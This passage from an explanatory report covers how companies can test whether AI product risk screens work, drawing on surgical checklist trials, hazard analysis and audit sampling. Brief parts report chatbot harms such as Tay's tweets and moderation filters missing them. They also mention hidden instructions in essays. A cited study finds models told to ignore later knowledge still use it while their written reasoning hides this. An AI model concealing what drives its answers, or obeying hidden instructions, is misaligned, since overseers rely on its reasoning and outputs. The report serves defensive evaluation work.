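Making a screening tool easier to use can make it less effective. Many of the tools were designed to disrupt a team's routine as little as possible, but some exist because that routine overlooks ethical problems. A form that never slows a team down may be popular because it doesn't make the team reconsider anything.

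The researchers chose the 27 tools for variety, so the sample can't show how common good evaluations are. Companies may also have unpublished internal results. But the field had no agreed measures of success, and it was unclear what a control group should be. Controlled experiments were still rare among the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed in 2026.

Berman and colleagues recommend that evaluators first write down how a tool is supposed to work, as a chain of "if" statements. For the essay chatbot, the chain might be:

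1. If the form asks about language background, the team will compare feedback on first- and second-language essays.
2. If the comparison shows a difference, the team will fix it before launch.
3. If the team fixes it, second-language pupils will get fairer feedback in real schools.

Researchers could then test each step separately. For instance, if the team never ran the comparison, a better question on the form wouldn't help much.

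### A study of 480 incidents with no comparison group

In a much larger study, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) analysed 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2020 to 2026. For 99.6% of the incidents, they found no evidence of a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires for high-risk uses of personal data. This finding alone does not show that companies could have prevented many of the incidents by doing the assessment.

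But every product in the sample had an incident. To tell whether assessment helps, we would also need to know how many products without incidents had an assessment. The table shows two imaginary markets, each with 1,000 products and 100 incidents.

| | Assessed products | Incidents among them | Products not assessed | Incidents among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market A | 10 | 1 (10%) | 990 | 99 (10%) |
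| Market B | 500 | 1 (0.2%) | 500 | 99 (19.8%) |

In both markets, 99% of incidents involve products that nobody assessed, so someone who looked only at the incidents couldn't tell the markets apart. But assessed products are no safer than the rest in Market A and about 100 times safer in Market B, though some of that difference might exist because careful companies are more likely to assess their products.

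The 99.6% doesn't show that companies skipped the assessment, either. The researchers used software to search incident reports and the database's other records for signs of compliance, mainly keywords. The reports are mostly news stories, and journalists rarely mention a company's internal paperwork. A journalist covering strange replies from Snap's My AI, for example, would have had little reason to mention the company's assessments of the chatbot.

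It is also unclear how the researchers arrived at this figure. Their table of coding rules covers nine sets of legal and voluntary requirements but omits the legal article on impact assessments, so readers can't tell what would have counted as evidence. By their count, EU privacy law applied to only 219 of the 480 incidents. But the remaining 0.4% matches 2 incidents out of 480 better than any whole number out of 219, so the percentage seems to be based on all 480, including the 261 to which the law didn't apply. For overall compliance with the privacy law, they labelled 92.2% of the 219 cases "insufficient evidence", a fairer description of a news story that doesn't mention an assessment.

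The sample leaves out deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, impersonation and copyright disputes. That makes some sense for a study of how companies monitor their own systems, but it means the study can't show whether early screening prevents these problems.

Mumtaz and colleagues put the most weight on a different result. Of the 24 incidents that a company's own monitoring had detected, they rated 87.5% as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's rule on monitoring products after sale, compared with 5.3% of the other 456. However, they judged compliance partly by how the incident came to light, so incidents that companies detected themselves would tend to score well almost by definition. The EU also adopted the AI Act only in June 2024, so companies did not have to comply with this rule in the earlier years.

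The researchers say the result doesn't prove cause and effect. They acknowledge that companies with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably misses problems companies fix quietly. Monitoring may still be very valuable, but all 24 of these cases were incidents too, so these cases can't show that monitoring prevents incidents, let alone that early screening does.

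Surveys of companies have similar problems. Suppose a firm that sells AI governance software surveys 1,000 managers and finds that companies with a review board report smaller losses from AI. The managers may be guessing, and those who set up a board have a reason to think it works. Companies with a board may also differ in size or use AI for less risky tasks. The firm profits if readers believe the boards caused the difference, so it should at least publish its questions and compare similar companies.

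### Surgical checklists worked in eight hospitals, then disappointed in Ontario

Medical researchers have tested a simple safety tool much more thoroughly. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team checks, for example, that it has the right patient, that it has given any necessary antibiotics and that no sponge is missing.

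*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The UK's National Health Service started a nationwide programme within weeks, and thousands of hospitals followed or expressed interest.

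Ontario provided a larger test when it required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the change and found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

Both studies compared patients before and after the change, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the results. A Norwegian trial reduced this problem by introducing the checklist to five surgical specialties one after another, in random order, so that some were using it while others were still waiting. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, who reported the trial in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), found a large fall in complications but no significant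 overall fall in deaths.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues | Haugen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario | 2, in Norway |
| Patients or operations without the checklist | 3,733 | 109,341 | 2,212 |
| Patients or operations with it | 3,955 | 106,370 | 2,263 |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% | 19.9% → 11.5% |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% (not significant) | 1.6% → 1.0% (not significant) |

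The complication rates aren't comparable between studies because the researchers defined and recorded complications differently. The Norwegian column also counts only operations in which staff used all three parts of the checklist. Complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points when all 3,083 operations after the checklist's introduction were included. Orthopaedic surgery rose from 33% to 55% of operations during the trial, but the improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for the changing mix.

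### Why the results differ

**Support for staff.** Each of the eight hospitals had a local leader, support from management and feedback on its weak points, and introduced the checklist in only one to four operating rooms. Ontario required no formal team training, and its hospitals introduced the checklist in different ways. But training can't be the whole explanation, because 97 of the 101 hospitals had some kind of special programme or education.

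Ontario's hospitals reported using the surgical checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At one Dutch hospital that required the checklist, staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients with a completed checklist, but Urbach and colleagues warn that those patients probably differed from the others. In an emergency, for example, staff may skip the checklist because the patient is already close to death.

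The eight hospitals may have had more room for improvement than Ontario's. Before the checklist, only 34% of their patients received all six of the basic safety measures that the researchers tracked, compared with 57% afterwards. If Ontario's hospitals already took most of these steps, the checklist could add less there. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, since about 61% went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals. In the 2009 study, the fall in deaths was significant only in the lower-income countries.

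Staff may work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. Complications may also have been falling anyway, and neither before-and-after study had a group of hospitals without the checklist for comparison. Studies that find an improvement are more likely to be published than those that don't.

The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. It is therefore very unlikely that the checklist roughly halved deaths across the province, as it seemed to do in the eight hospitals, but a smaller benefit is quite possible.

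Later reviews found similar results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 studies, including these three. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in 4 of 18 and rose in one. None of the significant falls in deaths occurred in a developed country.

Only four of the 25 studies had a concurrent control group. In one of them, a UK study by Morgan and colleagues, complications rose from 21.5% to 26.8% after staff started using the checklist and received teamwork training. In the control group, they fell from 27.1% to 25.7%. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the 2009 study, but the UK result comes from a single, fairly small study.

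In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) examined three analyses that each combined several studies. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications. However, most of the underlying studies were observational rather than randomised, and a standard quality check rated overall confidence in the three analyses' results as "critically low".

Some of the more encouraging evidence comes from a 2019 study of millions of Scottish hospital admissions by Ramsay and colleagues, summarised in the systematic review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The researchers linked the WHO surgical checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients, while other patients saw no similar improvement. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall the checklist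 caused.

The checklist probably prevents some complications where staff use it properly and would otherwise often miss basic steps. A company that copies a successful form without the training and management support may get a result closer to Ontario's.

### Separate teams find different hazards

Hospitals also try to predict what could go wrong before it does, which is closer to what an early AI screen does. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team maps a process step by step and lists the ways each step could fail. It then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10 on each of three scales, and multiplies the scores:

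risk priority = severity × probability × difficulty of detection

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) tested how well this kind of analysis works at two English hospitals. In 2009, a team at each hospital analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The researchers compared the results with 22 relevant incidents staff had reported over the previous three years.

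The teams had listed the type of failure behind 13 of the 22 incidents, a recall of 59%. With so few incidents, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 77%. Seven of the nine incidents they missed involved a patient not getting a dose at all, the most common type of failure in the records. The teams may have concentrated on how staff could carry out each step badly and overlooked the chance that staff might miss a step entirely.

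These incidents had happened before the teams met, so the study doesn't show how well the teams could predict future ones. Some team members may have known about them, in which case the 59% figure makes the teams look better than they were. But hospital staff don't report every incident, so the teams may have correctly listed failures that never appeared in the records.

A similar analysis of lung radiotherapy at a UK centre did not predict 13 of 38 identified incidents, according to *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*. Its recall of 66% was close to the result for the antibiotics.

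Multiplying the scores can also give very different failures the same priority. For the essay chatbot, a damaging reply to a pupil who describes abuse might score 10 for severity, 2 for probability and 3 for difficulty of detection. A wrong correction of a comma might score 2, 10 and 3. Both get a risk priority of 60, though hardly anyone would consider them equally urgent. Shebl and colleagues point out that the scores only rank failures from lower to higher. A severity of 10 isn't necessarily five times as bad as a severity of 2, so the product has no clear meaning.

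Results also depend on who does the analysis and which method they use. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service for patients on blood-thinning drugs. One was a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis. In the other, the Structured What If Technique, analysts ask "what if" questions about each step, such as what would happen if the clinic didn't get its patient list.

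Both workshops had five participants with the same mix of jobs, and both used the same facilitators and the same map of the service. The "what if" group found 61 risks in two hours, and the other group found 72 in six hours. Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other.

If each match counts as one shared risk, the groups shared at most 30 risks and together found at least 103 (61 + 72 − 30). The "what if" group therefore found at most 59% of the combined list, and the other group at most 70%. Their shares of all the real risks would be lower if there were some that neither group found. The lists also had little in common with the risks the service had found earlier through interviews and investigations of past incidents.

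Some of the difference could come from the people rather than the methods. Potts and colleagues describe an earlier test in which two teams used the same method on the same process but found only a few of the same risks. The teams also rated the severity of those risks differently, much like the raters in the Farsight study.

Participants found the London workshops useful and identified important hazards with both methods. But a team that finished either workshop with a list of more than 60 risks could easily have believed the list was nearly complete.

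### Which lessons carry over to AI products?

The surgical checklist mostly reminds staff to take steps that doctors already know are helpful, such as giving antibiotics within an hour before the first cut. In a screen at the idea stage, a team has to predict problems with a product that doesn't exist yet. A good result for the surgical checklist is therefore only weak evidence that asking "What could go wrong?" prevents AI incidents.

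Hazard analysis is a closer match, but the hospital teams had an easier task. They were analysing treatments that staff gave regularly, and they still missed about 4 in 10 of the recorded antibiotic incidents. The essay chatbot's team would have to predict how pupils will use a product that is new to them. The team would probably predict a smaller share of incidents, although a language model that suggests harms might narrow the gap.

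Parts of AI screening work like a surgical checklist, because some safeguards apply to many products. Any chatbot for children needs a rule for deleting their data and a tested response to a child who describes abuse. A company can require both and check that each team has them in place. The surgical evidence suggests that such a checklist helps most where teams often forget the steps on it.

Hospitals in Ontario reported almost perfect use of the checklist without a clear improvement for patients. Similarly, a company that reports screening 100% of its products has shown only that every team submitted a form. It would be more informative to report how many teams changed something and whether independent testers could confirm the change.

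The first good results from an AI screen will probably come from an enthusiastic company with close support from researchers, like the eight hospitals in 2009. Those results would justify a larger trial, but other companies shouldn't expect the same benefit from the form alone.

Outcomes are much harder to measure for AI than for surgery. A hospital records every operation and can count deaths and complications within 30 days. Nobody has a full list of AI products, and harm may take years to appear or affect people who never used the product. Reported incidents could also fall because journalists cover them less.

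### How a large company could test its screen

A company with many product teams could copy the Norwegian trial by drawing lots to decide the order in which teams start using a new screen. Every team would get it eventually, and teams still waiting would keep the company's existing review, so none would have to launch a product without any check. If a new language model made all products safer halfway through, teams with and without the new screen would both benefit, so the improvement wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the screen.

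People outside the product teams would then count incidents for at least a year after each launch, without knowing which products had been through the new screen. They would need to use the same sources for every product, such as complaints and a random sample of conversations. For harms that develop slowly, they would need other measures, such as how well pupils write without help.

The researchers should also count products the company drops. Suppose each group has 100 planned products, of which 5 would cause an incident. A new screen that stopped 10 products at random would prevent half an incident on average, because fewer products launched. If those 10 instead included 3 of the bad ones, only 2 of the remaining 90 would cause an incident. Reporting incidents per planned product and per launched product would show the difference between these cases, along with the number of good products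 the company lost.

The main obstacle is size. For a simple trial with two equal groups, the number of products needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the share of products with an incident under the old review, and *p*₂ is the share under the new screen. The 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

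| Share with an incident, old review | Share with an incident, new screen | Products needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | About 900 |
| 5% | 4% | About 6,700 |
| 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |

A staggered trial would probably need even more products, because those from the same team tend to have similar problems. A company with 100 planned products couldn't detect any of these differences, even if its screen worked well. Meta might carry out enough risk reviews to run such a trial alone, although many cover small updates that rarely cause incidents. Smaller companies would have to pool their results and agree on what counts as an incident.

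It may be easier to run this trial before the law requires screening everywhere. Haugen and colleagues note that researchers could no longer run a randomised trial of the surgical checklist in countries such as the UK, where it was already national policy. The EU's main duties for high-risk AI systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so companies still have time to compare different approaches. Researchers could then compare products launched before and after the rules took effect, as in Ontario. But companies may rush risky products out before the deadline, which would make later ones look safer even if the assessments achieved nothing.

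## How can a team measure what its own screen misses?

A company can learn a lot about its screen's recall without running a trial on thousands of products. It can:

- plant test cases with known problems
- have two reviewers rate the same products without seeing each other's answers
- send a random sample of automatically approved products to people
- replay past incidents using only what the team knew at the design stage

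These checks can show whether serious problems are getting through, which a company needs to know before it lets software approve products alone, but they can't show whether screening prevents harm.

### Plant cases with known problems

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that many airports test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take extra training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

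To test a product screen, someone outside the review team could write a plan for a fictional essay chatbot that emails parents a weekly summary of everything their child wrote. If a pupil described abuse at home, the email might go to the abuser. The plan would mention the email once, in a list of features, and go through the normal review process alongside real products. A second version without the email would show whether the screen flags the email itself or flags every product for children.

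If a company planted 40 test cases with known problems and the screen flagged 30, the screen's recall would be 75%, with a plausible range of about 60% to 86%. That figure covers only the kinds of problem the company planted. For example, staff who have never considered that pupils using the product might stop building their own arguments won't write a test case about it.

Good test cases are also hard to write. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 120 extracts from the technical documents of fictional AI systems, two-thirds of them meant to show violations of the EU's AI Act. Their early, simpler prompts produced obvious, unrealistic violations that almost any screen would have caught.

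Three legal experts rated how likely each final extract was to comply, on a scale of 1 to 5, and ten language models did the same. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but 7 extracts. OpenAI's o3 mini rated compliance higher than the experts did on 54% of the extracts and lower on only 2%. Lenient errors are more dangerous than harsh ones because they let bad products pass, so a company should count them separately. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh made it less lenient but also less accurate overall. All these models are at least a year old, so a company would need to repeat the test on the model it uses.

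The experts didn't always agree on the right answer either. They rated one extract about credit scoring 1, 5 and 5. A planted problem has to be clear enough that experts recognise it once someone points it out, but subtle enough to miss.

### Have two reviewers rate the same products

Reviewing the same product twice, with separate reviewers, shows how much the result depends on who reads the form. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, did this with papers in 2021, sending about 10% of its submissions to two committees that didn't know about each other. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that one committee flagged 23 of 882 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only 3 papers on both lists.

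If the committees had picked papers at random, they would have agreed on fewer than one on average, so the flags weren't entirely random. But most papers that one committee flagged would have passed the other. The organisers think reviewers were unsure what to flag. A company with similar results should probably clarify its criteria before hiring more reviewers.

The overlap can also give a rough estimate of what both reviewers missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reviewer finds 20 serious problems, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's problems. If she finds half of all problems, her 15 are half of a total of 30:

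estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together they found 25, so about 5 remain. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a more advanced version of this idea to help reviewers decide when to stop large document searches. The method did well in simulations.

The estimate is too low if both reviewers miss the same kinds of problems. If both spot problems with data storage and neither thinks about over-reliance, their lists will overlap heavily and seem almost complete. The estimate is too high if many flags are mistaken. The NeurIPS numbers would give a total of about 169 papers, but some of the original flags may have been wrong, so this is not a reliable count of unethical papers.

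Reviewers should write down the problem they found as well as a score. The Farsight study found that raters often disagree about severity. Two people can also flag the same product for unrelated reasons.

### Audit what the software approved

A company that automates its reviews can have people check a random sample of the automated approvals. According to Allyn and Bond, Meta says it audits automated decisions, but the size of the sample matters a lot. In the example below, software alone approves 90% of products, the upper limit in Meta's reported plans. All the numbers are invented.

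| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to people | 170 | 1,830 | 2,000 |
| Approved by software | 30 | 17,970 | 18,000 |
| Total | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

The software sends 170 of the 200 serious cases to people, a recall of 85%. It approves the other 30 without anyone seeing them, which is 1 in every 600 approvals.

Suppose auditors examine 300 approvals. Each has a 599 in 600 chance of being fine, so the chance that all 300 are fine is:

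(599/600)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

The audit would therefore find nothing about 61% of the time, even though 30 serious cases had passed.

An audit that finds no serious cases still puts an upper limit on how many the software missed. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, describes the "rule of 3". If *n* patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. If a team checks 300 approvals and finds no serious cases, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. Across 18,000 approvals, that allows for up to 180 missed cases. The software caught 170, so its recall could be as low as 170 out of 350, or 49%.

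To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the missed cases, the company needs a sample large enough that the chance of finding none is 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(599/600) ≈ 1,800

That is a tenth of all approvals. The Illinois General Assembly's *Administrative Code* similarly requires laboratories to re-screen at least 10% of the cervical cancer smears that each technician reads as negative. If each product audit took two hours, 1,800 audits would take 3,600 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs.

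Even then, the result would be imprecise. An audit of 1,800 would find three serious cases on average. If it found exactly three, the number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 88, which puts recall between 66% and 97%. The calculation also assumes auditors recognise every serious problem they see. If they recognised only half, the company would need to audit about 3,600 to have the same chance of finding one.

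Companies shouldn't copy a sample size from another field without checking what it was meant to achieve. In legal document searches, some teams settled on a sample of 2,399 documents, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021). That size was meant to estimate the share of relevant documents left behind to within two percentage points. For 18,000 approvals, that margin is 360 products, 12 times the number of serious cases that passed.

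A company can find missed cases with fewer audits by auditing a larger share of its risky products. If 3,000 of the approvals involved children and contained 15 of the 30 missed cases, about 600 audits in that group would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The company should still sample the other 15,000 approvals, because they contain the other half of the missed cases.

A team can also take a quick second look at everything it approved. *Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020) explains that laboratories in Wales rapidly re-screened every cervical slide that looked normal or inadequate. Experts recommended 60 seconds per slide because this was as effective at preventing missed cases as fully re-checking 10% of slides. At least two laboratories also planted slides with known abnormalities to test the second look. One minute for each of 18,000 approvals would take only 300 hours,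 but a product plan is much harder to judge at a glance than a slide. A company would have to plant its own test cases to find out whether a minute is enough.

Whichever method a company chooses, it should draw the sample before launch and hold those products until the audit is done.

### Replay past incidents

A replay starts with a product that later caused harm. Someone reconstructs its design-stage plan, and the company runs that plan through its current screen. For TikTok Lite, the plan would include the rewards users earn for watching videos and inviting friends, but not the European Commission's case.

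A writer who knows what went wrong may accidentally give the answer away by describing the feature that caused the failure in more detail than the original team did, so real planning documents are better where they exist. The reviewers also shouldn't know which products failed. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes a careful version of this from Poland's cervical screening programme, in which three expert pathologists re-read 374 slides that might have been wrongly cleared, mixed with 866 others. A company could mix its replayed incidents with products that have run for years without a known problem, which would also reveal the screen's false alarms.

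*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replayed real failures, but it tested filters that check a live chatbot's messages, not reviews of a product's design. The researchers work at Giskard, a company that sells AI testing, so they have a commercial interest in showing that existing safeguards fall short. They reviewed more than 700 incidents, collected 68 harmful conversations, and wrote a corrected version of each in which the chatbot behaves properly. They then ran both sets through ten moderation systems, five of which appear below.

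| System | Harmful conversations caught | Corrected conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 of 68 (76%) | 35 of 68 (51%) |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 of 68 (69%) | 8 of 68 (12%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 of 68 (49%) | 1 of 68 (1%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 of 68 (12%) | 0 of 68 |
| Perspective | 7 of 68 (10%) | 0 of 68 |

Across all ten systems, detection rates ranged from 10% to 76% and false alarm rates from 0% to 51%. The paper's own false positive rates differ because their denominator is the number of flags. The most common problem was false information, which a filter can't detect if it can't look up the facts.

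Half the test conversations were harmful, a far higher share than in normal use. If only 1 in 100 real conversations were harmful, the LangChain evaluator would raise about 17 false alarms for each harmful conversation it caught. The results are also a rough guide at best because they draw on only 68 public incidents.

Three general-purpose language models did better, catching 75% to 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagging 3% to 7% of the corrected ones. But the researchers gave them a list of hazards based on the same incidents, and one of the three, GPT-4o, had drafted the corrected versions. The models' training data may also have included accounts of the incidents.

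### Why a model may already know the answer

A language model can seem to predict an incident that was in its training data. If a team asks it to assess a plan for a friendly Twitter chatbot, its answer might draw on reports of Microsoft's Tay, which in 2016 posted tweets denying the Holocaust and is one of the RealHarm cases.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models did better on questions whose answers were probably in their training data, and the instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. It removed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics, perhaps because elections get so much coverage. Knowledge of famous AI incidents could be just as hard to suppress. Reading the models' reasoning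 wouldn't have exposed the problem, because at least 98% of their written explanations mentioned nothing from after the cut-off.

Some of the remaining advantage may be legitimate. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that models have more information about periods close to the end of their training data, even when that data doesn't include the answers. Four of the five models they tested appeared to have memorised answers to questions that were settled only after their training ended. So a company can't measure leakage just by comparing a model's scores on old and new incidents.

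A vague memory is enough to distort a replay. Suppose a model would honestly give a product a 40% chance of causing an incident, and the incident did happen. The forecast is off by 0.6, or 0.36 when squared, which is a standard way to score forecasts. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls to 0.09. Half of the leaked information has removed three-quarters of the error. More generally, if the memory moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth, the share of the error it removes is:

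*w* × (2 − *w*)

Zhang and Stadie conclude that the distortion is greatest for events that surprised people and that the training data covered well. Those are also the incidents a team would most like to replay.

The safest test cases are incidents that first became public after the model's training ended, and near misses that the company never published. The team should turn off web search. It should also check the date of the earliest news report on each incident, because articles about one incident can appear months or years apart, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

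A fair replay needs more than newer products. Tang and colleagues also tested RiskLens on products from the 20 months after its original data. A language model rated the past incident RiskLens chose above the alternative in 85.3% of comparisons, almost the same share as for the earlier products. This suggests that the tool works on newer products, but not that it would have predicted what went wrong with them.

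### When to screen again

A pass covers only the product that the team described. These changes to the essay chatbot should each trigger a new screen:

| Trigger | Example | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| New users | Primary schools adopt a chatbot built for teenagers | Can a nine-year-old recognise bad advice? |
| New model | The company switches to a cheaper language model | Is the feedback still fair to second-language writers? |
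| New data | The chatbot starts to store essays from earlier years | Who can read them, and for how long? |
| New ability to act | The chatbot can email parents or enter marks | What could it do before a teacher notices? |
| Near miss | A teacher stops a damaging reply before the pupil sees it | Could other products make the same mistake? |

When a product gains new abilities to act, its team needs new test cases as well as new questions. Older incidents mostly involve systems that produced text, images or decisions, and general incident databases often don't record how an AI agent came to take a harmful action. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) presents a collection that does, including for failures that involved no attacker. The essay chatbot's team could use it to check whether its tests cover only hidden instructions in essays or also cases in which the chatbot emails the wrong parent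 without any such instruction.

Some problems grow without any change that would trigger a screen, so it also helps to audit on a fixed schedule. Mumtaz and colleagues propose external audits every three months for systems with safety or discrimination risks and yearly audits for the least risky ones. They haven't tested whether this schedule works better than any other.

After each complaint, incident or near miss, someone should compare the original screening form with what happened. If no question covered the problem, the form may need a new one. If the team gave a wrong answer, the form could ask for evidence.

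The company can test a new question on old forms before adopting it. For example, after teachers report that pupils have stopped planning their own essays, it might ask whether the same people will use a product every week for months. If that question flagged 400 of last year's 18,000 automatic approvals, people could review them all, but if it flagged 9,000, the company would need to narrow it. The team should also set aside a few incidents while writing the question, then check whether it flags any of them, because it may otherwise flag only the case it was based on.

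Adding new incidents to a tool doesn't necessarily improve its questions. RiskLens adds incidents every month without retraining, but its extra features came from 21 people who used it and explained what it had missed. A company likewise needs someone whose job is to change the form. When a new question proves useful, that person should also apply it to products already on sale, since they were screened without it.
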